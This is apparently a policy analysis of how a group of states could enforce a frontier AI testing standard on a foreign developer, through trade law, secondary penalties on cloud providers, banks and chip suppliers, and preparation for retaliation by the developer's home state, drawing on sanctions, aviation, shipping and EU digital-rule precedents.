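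In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), Canada and Norway challenged an EU ban on products from seal hunts, which many Europeans regard as cruel. The Appellate Body accepted that public morals could justify a sales ban even though much of the hunting happened outside the EU. The EU still lost, because the ban's exception for Inuit hunters in practice favoured those in Greenland over those in Canada. The Appellate Body did not decide how far a state may go in protecting interests outside its territory. As with jurisdiction, A would have a stronger case over a model on sale in A than over one that D uses only at home.

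The outcome in both cases, and in the gambling case, depended on unequal treatment, and A's most likely temptation is to exempt its own developers. Excluding D would send its customers to local rivals, so D's home state would search A's conduct for signs of protectionism. If A had let a domestic company release an untested model the year before, A would probably lose the dispute.

Losing a WTO dispute over a ban might not change much, because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government can block a ruling by appealing it. But the EU and China belong to a group of members that have agreed to use arbitration instead, so China could obtain a final ruling against a European ban on DeepSeek. The United States has not joined the group and would be more likely to answer a ban with tariffs than with a WTO complaint.

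## Penalising the firms that supply, fund or use a non-compliant developer

A market ban does not hurt developer D if D sells nothing in state A. But D still rents computers, pays suppliers through banks and buys insurance. Many of the firms it deals with sell in A, so A can penalise them instead.

### The choice a third party faces

A secondary penalty makes a third party choose between doing business with the developer and selling in the adopting state's market. The state announces that any firm that keeps dealing with the developer in listed ways will lose the right to sell there. The threat works only on a third party that values that market more than its business with the developer.

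Suppose a cloud provider earns $2 billion a year in profit from D and $6 billion in the three adopting states, of which $3 billion comes from A, $1.8 billion from B and $1.2 billion from C. It will drop D if

p × M > G

where M is its profit in the states that make the threat, G is the profit it gives up by dropping D, and p is the chance that it loses M if it keeps D. With p at 0.5, the provider would risk an average loss of $3 billion to keep $2 billion, so it drops D. It would keep D if it put the chance below one in three.

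| Situation | Expected loss from keeping D | Loss from dropping D | Provider's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three states, p = 0.5 | $3.0bn | $2.0bn | Drop D |
| p falls to 0.3 | $1.8bn | $2.0bn | Keep D |
| Only A makes the threat | $1.5bn | $2.0bn | Keep D |
| D's business grows to $3.5bn | $3.0bn | $3.5bn | Keep D |
| Provider would lose only public contracts, a quarter of its profit there | $0.75bn | $2.0bn | Keep D |
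| Only A makes the threat, but other customers take three-quarters of D's computers | $1.5bn | $0.5bn | Drop D |

While advanced chips are scarce, a provider can replace D's business fairly easily, so A may succeed alone. The threat is much weaker if the provider owns a large stake in D or is part of the same company, as Google's cloud business and its AI laboratory are.

The provider will also consider whether A would carry out its threat. A's hospitals and banks run on the same cloud, so expelling the provider would hurt them far more than losing D's model would. A threatened fine is more credible. At a p of 0.5, any fine above $4 billion would make the provider drop D, and A could collect it because the provider has property in A.

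### American sanctions on foreign banks

The United States has used this method most, and mainly against banks. A Turkish bank, for example, usually makes dollar payments through an account at an American bank, called a correspondent account. Ordinary American sanctions forbid Americans to deal with a listed company but do not bind the Turkish bank. Under secondary sanctions, the Turkish bank can lose its correspondent account if it deals with that company.

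On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which let the Treasury sanction foreign banks that support Russia's military industry, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia's Military-Industrial Base*. The Treasury may restrict or close a bank's correspondent accounts, or freeze its American property. Koning (2024), who writes a blog about money, reports that the Treasury listed about 1,200 people and companies, and that a bank could lose access to those accounts for doing business with them. At first, banks could still serve other Russians, even those under ordinary sanctions, but in June 2024 the Treasury extended the penalties to banks serving nearly anyone it had sanctioned over the war. A bank could lose its access for a significant transaction it made "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin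 Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024).

Banks reacted within weeks. Turkish banks stopped all transactions with Russian banks in January 2024, according to Moneyness' *The first round of U.S. secondary sanctions on Russia is working* (2024). Turkey's exports to Russia fell by a third in the first quarter, to $2.1 billion. Its exports of civilian goods with military uses to Russia and neighbouring countries fell by 40%, so traders had not simply rerouted them through Kazakhstan or Georgia, according to Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*, which cites the Financial Times. China's exports to Russia were almost 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, after large Chinese banks restricted payments, according to The Moscow Times' *Despite Putin's Boasts, US Sanctions Threat Cuts Vital Chinese Exports to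 Russia* (2024).

These figures only compare one year with the year before. The rouble had weakened and trade had grown quickly in 2023, so exports might have fallen somewhat anyway. No study appears to isolate the effect of the order. The banks' quick reaction is good evidence that the threat changed what they did, but the effect on Russia as a whole was much smaller. *Russia's weak spot*, a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that Russia's imports fell by about 8% and its exports by just over 1% in the first eight months of 2024.

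Russian importers found other ways to pay. Some paid through third countries at a higher cost, according to the Bank of Finland's BOFIT *Weekly Review 20/2024* (2024). Others registered subsidiaries abroad or hired payment agents, as bne IntelliNews reported in *US financial sanctions on Russia are working*.

There is better research on the export bans that Western countries had imposed in 2022. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in imports covered by sanctions with the change in other imports. Direct imports of the banned goods fell by 55%, but total imports of them, including those that arrived by other routes, fell by only 27%. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) describes some of these routes. Traders used middlemen, probably declared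 banned goods as similar permitted ones, or sent goods through Russia to a neighbouring country where they never arrived. The data in *Trade Sanctions* run only to the end of 2023, so they show how much trade got around the bans before the threat to foreign banks could have had much effect.

D would find evasion harder than Russia did, because D needs tens of thousands of advanced chips running together and few companies can supply them, while a Russian factory can buy a machine from any of thousands of traders. But A has no threat as strong as cutting companies off from dollars. European companies left Iran to keep their access to dollars, even though an EU law prohibited them from complying with US sanctions, according to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2025).

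### Public lists and market pressure

Some penalties work without anyone ordering third parties to act. The Financial Action Task Force publishes two lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering. It can ask its members to take countermeasures against countries on its "black list". Being on the longer "grey list" means only that a country has agreed to fix its weaknesses under closer monitoring. But banks have to consider where their clients' money comes from, and many question clients in a listed country more closely or stop serving them.

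The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made financing terrorism a crime, in the way the task force requires, sooner than unlisted countries did. She argues that banks and investors treat the list as information about risk, so governments hurry to get off it. Her argument is strongest for countries that compete for foreign money.

A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, using data on 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was grey-listed. That is a large fall for a measure with no formal penalty. Some of it may have other causes, because a country with failing institutions is more likely both to be listed and to frighten investors. Kida and Paetzold controlled for many economic conditions, but they could not fully rule out other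 causes because countries are not listed at random.

A, B and C could publish a similar list of frontier AI developers that refuse testing. It would cost little, and D would have no order to challenge in court. But if D had the best model, many customers would probably ignore the list unless using a listed model had consequences for them. Banks respond to the grey list partly because their own regulators will ask about it. A could create the same pressure by making a hospital that uses a listed model explain in writing why it needs the model, and by letting courts treat the listing as evidence of negligence if the model causes harm.

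### Who controls the chokepoints in AI

A secondary penalty works best at a chokepoint, where the developer cannot easily find another supplier. The AI supply chain has unusually many chokepoints. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each item on the main international control list for nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

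| Input | Main suppliers | Usefulness to adopting states |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials (US) | Hard to replace, but slow to affect one developer |
| Chip and memory manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | High if these governments take part |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (US), Huawei (China) | Low if the designer shares D's home state |
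| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US), Alibaba (China) | Fairly high, as the American firms sell heavily abroad |
| Model hosts | Hugging Face and GitHub (US), ModelScope (China) | Low, as users can copy models elsewhere |
| Payments | Visa and Mastercard (US), Swift (Belgium) | Moderate against consumer sales |
| Insurance | Munich Re (Germany), Swiss Re (Switzerland), Lloyd's (Britain) | Untested, and a rich developer can do without |
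| Corporate users | Firms in every state | High on the adopting state's own territory |

Adopting states in Europe and Asia could control the early steps of the chip supply chain, while American companies control most of the later ones. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It sells these machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips to a cloud provider, which rents them to D. If the Netherlands blocked ASML's sales because of D, it would harm every other buyer of chips, and D could keep using the chips it already had. The Dutch government could instead let ASML keep selling on condition that chips made with its machines do not go to listed developers. TSMC and Nvidia would then have to track where their chips went. The United States could respond by withholding American parts that ASML needs.

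Threatening to penalise a supplier that is hard to replace can delay a project, even if it doesn't stop it. In December 2019 the threat of American sanctions made the Swiss company Allseas stop laying pipe for Nord Stream 2, a pipeline between Russia and Germany. Few other companies could do the work, but Russia finished the pipeline with its own ships in September 2021. A delay of almost two years would be very long for an AI developer that has to release a new model every few months to keep its customers.

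Payment firms and insurers are easier for D to avoid. Card companies could stop subscriptions to D's chatbot by refusing to process payments, but business customers can pay by bank transfer. Losing insurance would matter if D's lenders or data centres require it, though a rich developer can set money aside for its own losses. When the G7 countries barred their insurers in 2022 from covering tankers that carried Russian oil sold above a set price, Russia assembled a fleet of old tankers that operated without those insurers.

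The governments that hold important inputs also have close ties to the United States. In November 2026 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and six other countries signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains, and the Netherlands, Germany and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to Anews. The declaration does not stop these governments from penalising an American developer's suppliers, but they would be using the supply chain against the United States soon after agreeing with it to protect that chain.

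### American control over chips made abroad

The United States regulates foreign suppliers through the **foreign direct product rule**. Ordinary export controls cover goods that leave a country, but this rule also covers goods that have never been in the United States and contain no American parts, if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment to make them (Mondaq, *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*). In 2020 the US government used a version of the rule to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei lost most of its smartphone business abroad, but by 2023 it was again selling phones with advanced chips, this time made in China.

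The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, added further versions of the foreign direct product rule in December 2024 (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024)). They covered foreign chipmaking tools that contain even one American-designed chip, and officials told companies to presume that all foreign chipmaking tools contain one. A Korean toolmaker might therefore need an American licence to ship a Korean machine to China. Tools shipped from the Netherlands and Japan were exempt because those countries had comparable controls, which amounts to an equivalence decision.

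The rule depends on a product's link to American technology, whoever owns the product. The United States can therefore apply it to companies with no American office, but most other governments would gain little from copying it because their countries' technology is in fewer of the products that developers need.

#### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies have not been able to buy the most advanced American chips legally, but for several years they appeared free to rent them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries bought the chips and sold the computing power to Chinese customers over the internet, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A Chinese company could also try to buy chips through a subsidiary abroad, though guidance in May 2026 confirmed that such purchases needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was (Crowell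 & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)).

BIS (2026) announced a rule against the rental route on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), requires a supplier to get an American licence when it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

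The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 of them, which matches the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips. A Chinese company cannot stay under the threshold by renting 500 chips in each of several connected buildings, because officials add up the computing power of data centres that share work.

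The rule also applies to chips already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian data centre bought 5,000 chips to serve local banks and now wants to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia that needs an American licence. The operator is responsible even if another company imported the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator that was already serving such customers has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue, or it may face limits on future chips.

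Suppliers must do much of the checking. They must find out who owns the data centre's customers, and if the data centre's operator will not tell them, officials presume the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rule also covers a customer that rents computers in its own name but trains a model for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies that run only recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement.

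Although this is formally a rule about chips rather than a secondary penalty, it gives the Malaysian operator a similar choice between its Chinese customer and its future supply of American chips. That threat will last only while American chips are clearly the best. It is too early to know how many operators will comply.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it control over remote access. BIS now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals. A data-centre operator could reasonably complain that it had relied on the earlier advice. An adopting state should legislate for the power to restrict such rentals before it needs to use that power.

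The purpose also differs from that of an AI safety standard. A Chinese developer can't regain access by testing its models, because the rule depends mainly on where a company is headquartered. In January 2026 the same bureau began considering licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). If A copied the method, it should list developers of any nationality that refuse the test and remove each one as soon as it passes.

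### Enforcing the standard through corporate users

Most adopting states control no chips and no cloud provider, but all of them have companies that use AI. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call states without leading developers "deployer states" and argue that they can still enforce their rules. A deployer, such as a bank that builds a customer-service tool on D's model, is usually a local company, so its regulator needs no help from abroad. Hacker et al. expect many deployers to compete with one another, so each would have less power to resist than a giant developer. They also expect deployers that follow the rules to report rivals that do not. Deployers have their own reasons to want safer models and to share liability with developers.

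The argument is strong for sales in A. Suppose three-quarters of D's $4 billion in sales there come from companies, and A fines any company that uses a listed model. If nine-tenths of that business stops, D loses $2.7 billion in revenue and, at its usual margin, about $1.08 billion in profit, more than twice the yearly cost of complying. D's customers in A could not ignore an order to stop buying, even though D could ignore an order to stop selling.

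A should publish the list of banned models and give companies time to switch. A small insurer that built its claims system on D's model did nothing wrong and might need six months to move to another.

Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers can't deal with every risk and that regulating developers remains much harder. They suggest that deployer states cooperate on technical standards that developers must meet to sell there. This wouldn't cover a model that D uses only in its own laboratories, because D isn't selling it and a bank in A therefore has no purchase to refuse.

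#### Open-weight models

The argument is weaker for an open-weight model, because a company in A can run it on its own computers without a contract or any other contact with D. The company can also retrain and rename the model. A's inspectors would have to examine the company's software or rely on an employee to report the model's use.

A fine on users would still deter most banks and hospitals, which keep records and have licences to lose, but not criminals, who already break more serious laws. It would also cost D little, because D earns nothing directly from free copies, though it might lose business customers who pay it to run the model for them.

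An Economist article republished by Mint considers the same problem for the United States. Most of China's best models are open-weight and only months behind American ones. The United States could ban them and punish foreigners who use them, but the article argues that China's huge home market would still support their developers. A, B and C together account for only a fifth of D's sales, so they would have even less influence over a developer with such a large home market. A ban would also leave foreign users without a useful alternative if the United States again cut off their access to its models.

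Open weights make testing easier for A, because its experts can download the model and test it without D's permission. They won't see D's training records or earlier versions, but they can find out whether the model helps a novice to attack a hospital network. If the model passes, A could allow companies to use it, perhaps with added safeguards. If it fails, A can warn hospitals about the attacks it makes easier, which helps them more than fining other users does. But D has already released the weights by then, so A would still need to persuade D to test its next model before publishing it.

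### The legal dispute over secondary penalties

Governments that oppose secondary penalties usually make two legal objections. The first is that the penalising state has no jurisdiction. A Turkish bank that handles a lira payment to a Turkish exporter, for example, does nothing in the United States. The second is that the penalty unlawfully intervenes in another state's affairs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not coerce another over matters the other is free to decide, such as its economic system and foreign policy. On this view, the United States coerces Turkey by making it too expensive for Turkish banks to follow Turkey's own policy on Russia.

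The usual defence of these penalties is that a state may close its own market. Kenyon, in *Secondary Sanctions*, concedes that the United States cannot dictate what a foreigner does at home, in local currency and with no American connection. But it can forbid Americans to deal with that foreigner, who can then choose between continuing the conduct and doing business with Americans. The *Nicaragua* judgment gives this defence some support, because the International Court of Justice did not regard the American trade embargo as an unlawful intervention.

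The reply is fairly convincing when the penalty is only the loss of access, as long as the state has not promised that access in a trade agreement. It is weaker when the state fines a foreign company for dealing with another foreign company abroad, because the state is then regulating their conduct and needs a legal basis for jurisdiction. This is a problem for A, because its threat to fine the cloud provider was more credible than its threat to expel it. A could avoid part of the problem by requiring any provider that wants to sell to its government to sign a contract promising not to rent computers to listed developers, and to pay a fixed sum if it breaks that promise. The provider would owe the money because it had signed the contract, and A could collect it through its own courts.

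The home state is free to decide whether to adopt a treaty, so it has a stronger argument that A is coercing it if A says it will punish D's suppliers until the home state joins. A could instead end the penalty when D passes the test, whatever D's government does, and say that it is protecting its own residents from one product.

The European Union has long condemned American secondary sanctions as contrary to international law. But in July 2025 it barred its own companies from dealing with two small Chinese banks that it accused of helping Russia avoid sanctions. The EU can point out that the ban binds only Europeans, which is much the same defence as Kenyon's. Still, a European government that objected to every form of secondary penalty would find the ban difficult to explain.

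### The cost to bystanders

Firms that face a secondary penalty often refuse more business than the law requires. The December 2023 order initially covered about 1,200 names, but Turkish banks stopped all payments with Russian banks and only slowly resumed them for a "green list" of products. BOFIT reported that large Chinese banks grew nervous about any payment that might have even a slight connection to sanctions and demanded extensive paperwork from both sides. According to bne IntelliNews, small Russian firms suffered more than large ones.

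This caution is rational. Suppose a bank earns $500 from a payment and would lose $6 billion if the payment turned out to be forbidden. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that loss costs the bank $6,000 on average, so it refuses. The phrase "knowingly or unknowingly" gives the bank more reason to refuse, because it cannot fully protect itself by checking.

If A threatened cloud providers in the same way, the providers might drop every small customer from D's home state, including universities and start-ups that have never trained a frontier model. A hospital in a country with no part in the dispute could lose a diagnostic tool because it runs on D's model. The November chip rule is already affecting companies outside its main target. Designers of advanced chips in Israel, for example, can't qualify as "authorized" under its tighter controls on chip factories, so they face immediate disruption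 unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A can reduce this harm by stating exactly which developers and services its penalty covers. It should protect a provider that checked the list and kept a record, even if a customer lied to it. It should give existing customers several months to leave, and exempt hospitals and emergency services for longer. These exceptions leave D some room to evade the penalty, since it could rent computers through a customer that looks harmless. That risk seems acceptable when the breach is a missed test, though A might reasonably be stricter if the model had already caused a serious attack.

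### Proposals to penalise states

Some proposals target governments instead. Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would deny advanced chips to uncertified states, an option that Trager and colleagues also considered. He models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it would build on existing American export controls.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much stricter agreement. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence. A coalition led by the United States and China would use economic sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to put pressure on states that do not join, and could disrupt dangerous projects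 if necessary.

Both proposals avoid the problem of a careless developer moving to a permissive country, because that country would be short of chips. But they rely heavily on American participation, and the United States may be the state that refuses in the case A faces. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in principle withhold tools and manufacturing from it, but American companies design most of the chips their AI industries use, and all four depend on the United States for much of their defence. Chip denial is a more realistic threat against a smaller home state that imports its chips, but it would also cut off universities and hospitals there that have nothing to do with the developer.

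## Preparing for the home state's response

If state A fines developer D, shuts it out of the market or threatens its suppliers, D's home state may forbid D to comply, punish A, keep D's models from A's residents, or offer to negotiate. A should prepare for each response before it passes its law, while the law is still easy to change, because any change made after the home state has issued a threat will look like a concession.

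### Laws that forbid compliance

A blocking statute makes it illegal for companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU adopted Regulation 2271/96 after the US Congress had passed laws penalising foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex. Its main provisions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union set out in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), work as follows:

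- Courts and authorities in the EU may not recognise or enforce foreign decisions based on the listed laws (Article 4).
- People and companies in the EU may not comply with those laws, unless the European Commission lets them because refusing would seriously damage their interests or the EU's (Article 5).
- A company can claim its losses from whoever caused them (Article 6).
- Each member state sets its own penalties (Article 9). Germany's maximum fine is €500,000.

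The case began after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions, which the EU then added to the annex. Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Germany, bought its phone and internet connections from Telekom Deutschland and always paid on time. But Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, and in November 2018 Telekom cancelled the contracts with immediate effect. A Hamburg court made it keep to the notice periods, so in December it gave ordinary notice without stating reasons. The bank sued, claiming that Telekom's only motive was to obey the American sanctions.

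The Court of Justice held that the ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. A company may end a contract without explaining why, but if the evidence suggests that it was following the sanctions, it has to prove that it wasn't. But a German court had to weigh the statute's aims against Telekom's probable losses in the United States before it could treat Telekom's notice as void. This weakens the statute where it matters most, because the companies with the most to lose in America have the best argument for obeying American law.

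No full count exists of how often companies obeyed the blocking law over the foreign one, but the evidence suggests that few did. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the sanctions, tracked 232 companies and business associations in *Foreign Investment in Iran* (2018). By September 2018, 71 planned to leave Iran and 19 planned to stay, so 79% of those with a known plan were leaving. The rest had not decided or had not announced a decision. The list includes Asian companies that EU law does not bind, and some of those staying, such as Nestlé, sold food, which the sanctions generally exempted. Among European companies in the world's 500 largest, only Renault said it intended to resist American pressure, but in July one of its executives said it would suspend operations.

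Most of the 86 respondents to the European Commission's 2021 consultation on the statute thought it had failed to protect European companies, and they blamed a lack of awareness and enforcement (*Summary of Results of the Open Public Consultation*, 2021). Companies are supposed to notify the Commission when the listed laws affect them, but it received only 28 notifications about the Iran sanctions between August 2018 and March 2021, according to WorldECR's *EU Blocking Statute notifications 'vary widely by member state'*. The Dutch institute Clingendael attributes the statute's failure to European companies' exposure to the American market. Telekom's case supports that view, since the company risked half its group's turnover if it defied the American sanctions and a €500,000 fine if it obeyed them.

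China's rules may be harder to ignore. Since 2021, its commerce ministry has been able to forbid compliance with foreign laws that restrict Chinese companies' dealings with third countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them, so DeepSeek could sue a cloud provider that dropped it because of threats from A. The Data Security Law is a more direct obstacle to a safety standard. It bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, which could prevent a Chinese developer from sending A its test records.

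American legislators have proposed similar measures. The PROTECT USA Act, introduced in the Senate in March 2025, would forbid many American companies to comply with foreign rules on environmental and labour standards in their supply chains. Congress could extend the same approach to AI testing. The No Censors on our Shores Act would deny entry to foreign officials who censor Americans' speech. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill. Wyoming legislators have also considered letting people sue foreign governments over censorship orders, but federal immunity law, which defeated 4chan's suit against Ofcom, would probably obstruct such suits.

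If D's home state passed such a law, D would compare the penalties. Suppose A, B and C are certain to exclude D unless it takes the required tests. Complying then earns D $2.7 billion a year after the cost of the tests, so only a larger expected penalty at home would deter it. A fine the size of Germany's would be too small. But a home government can also prosecute executives or cancel public contracts, and D probably earns more at home than in the three adopting states together. A blocking statute could therefore deter an American or Chinese developer more effectively than the EU's statute deterred Telekom.

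A can lower the risk of a direct conflict by making the test a condition of selling a model, without separately ordering D to comply. If the home state then forbids the test, D cannot sell the model in A but has broken no law there. A could also run the test itself through D's ordinary API, so that D need not send any records abroad. This would be shallower than a test with full access, but the home state would find it hard to prohibit without also prohibiting sales.

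### Emissions charges on foreign airlines

When the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions, foreign governments responded with a ban on compliance and threats of trade retaliation. From January 2012, airlines had to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted by flights landing in or taking off from the EU, including emissions outside Europe. American airlines complained that a flight from San Francisco to London produced only about 9% of its emissions in EU airspace.

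The airlines and their trade association sued in Britain, and the case reached the Court of Justice as C-366/10. In December 2011 the court upheld the scheme. It held that the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty, did not bind the EU because the EU had never joined it. It also held that the EU could apply the scheme because the aircraft were at European airports, and could count emissions elsewhere when calculating what an airline owed. The court rejected the argument that the charge was a fuel tax, which an agreement with the United States prohibited.

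The charge was small. Airlines received 85% of the allowances free in the first year, and the European Commission expected the scheme to add only a few euros to most tickets. Other governments objected mainly to the principle. In February 2012 China banned its airlines from taking part without permission, and 23 countries meeting in Moscow agreed on a list of possible countermeasures. Airbus said China was holding back aircraft orders worth about $12 billion. American airlines reported their emissions, but eight Chinese and two Indian airlines missed the deadline.

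The Chinese airlines obeyed their own government rather than the EU, whereas most European companies in Iran had obeyed the American government rather than their own. In both cases the companies obeyed whichever government could hurt them more. The Chinese government owned the largest airlines, so it had little need to fine them.

In September 2012 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill letting the transport secretary forbid American airlines to take part. On 12 November the European Commission proposed suspending the scheme for flights to and from countries outside Europe, saying it wanted to give talks at the International Civil Aviation Organization a chance. President Obama signed the bill two weeks later, although the EU had already conceded the main point. The EU kept the charge on flights within Europe, including those by foreign airlines, and has extended the exemption for long-haul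 flights several times.

The pressure had some effect on the talks. In 2016 members of the organisation agreed on a global scheme, under which airlines pay for projects that are supposed to cancel out the growth in their emissions. It is weaker than the European scheme, which limits total emissions, but governments had discussed aviation emissions for more than a decade without agreeing on anything comparable. A should therefore expect that a strong legal case will not prevent retaliation, and that the home state may target an unrelated industry, as happened with Airbus, which had more influence over European governments than the officials who ran the emissions scheme.

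### The shipping emissions framework

A rule made by nearly all the world's governments might seem safer from retaliation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has 176 member states. In April 2025 they approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce more than 85% of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Ships that exceeded its fuel-emissions limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would help developing countries clean up their shipping.

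Governments still had to adopt the draft formally. Four days before they met in October 2025, the United States threatened supporting governments with extra port fees, visa limits for ships' crews and sanctions on officials. It had also raised the possibility of tariffs. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning the meeting for a year, and governments agreed by 57 votes to 49. Adoption required a two-thirds majority, but adjournment required only a simple one, so opponents could delay the framework without voting it down. Greece and Cyprus, EU members with large shipping industries, abstained.

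In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the Net-Zero Framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The framework was unchanged after the spring meeting, but members could now propose amendments. It was still largely intact after another round of talks in September (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). Five more days of talks in late November did not settle the remaining disputes, and PortNews reports that the IMO then extended its main meeting into the day it had reserved for a possible vote on adoption.

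On 3 December, governments approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the new text replaces the two tiers of emissions targets with a single tier, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. A shipping company that exceeded its limit could also comply by investing in clean shipping projects, and could make a profit because it would keep the returns. The measures would start in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and even this text may not pass. Tuvalu's foreign minister has spoken of taking the matter to the International Court of Justice.

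Oil producers, like the United States, had their own reasons to oppose the framework. MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the head of the International Chamber of Shipping said in May that many governments still could not adopt it without further changes. Most members, including the EU and China, still support the framework, but a minority has delayed it for more than a year. The supporters had not agreed to help any small state that the United States punished, so each faced the threats alone. An AI standard that depended on a vote of all UN members would have the same weakness, whereas A, B and C can adopt theirs without asking the home state.

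### US pressure on European digital rules

The EU's rules for large technology companies are already law, so the United States has had to target their enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US trade representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in the United States, including SAP, Siemens, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the country: Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, and four people who worked for groups that campaign against online hate speech and disinformation.

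The threats continued in 2026. In June President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that were planning new taxes on digital services (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). On 21 July *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restrictions in its app store (The News International's *Trump orders EU trade probe over $1B Google fine*, 2026).

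Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day and said that the EU's penalties would be "entirely reversed". Mason noted in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that a new investigation would take months, although Trump could revive an old one into digital taxes. It is not clear that officials ever opened the investigation Trump announced. On 28 November, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a conservative opinion column in Townhall, was still urging him to start it formally. There is no public sign that the Commission has withdrawn the fine.

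The United States has another way to apply pressure. On 25 November its trade representative concluded a separate investigation into excess factory capacity and proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, rising to 20% if the US government is dissatisfied with the EU's commitments, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The United States could use the threat of the higher rate in a dispute over digital rules, although the finding does not concern them. The EU rejected the finding and said it expected any tariff to respect the 15% ceiling in its 2025 trade agreement with the United States (Frankl (2026), *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*).

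#### The complaint of discrimination

American critics complain that Europe writes its rules to target successful American companies while subsidising their European competitors. Most of the companies subject to the DMA's strictest duties are American. Townhall quotes a French minister who described the roughly $5 billion from a Google competition fine as "a new revenue stream" that could reduce member states' payments to the EU budget.

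European regulators reply that the DMA applies equally to every "gatekeeper", a platform that many businesses depend on to reach customers. Ireland's ambassador in Washington said of the Google fine, "We do not discriminate", according to Mason. Gatekeepers qualify by size and number of users, and they include China's ByteDance and the Dutch-based travel site Booking.com, though Booking's parent company is American.

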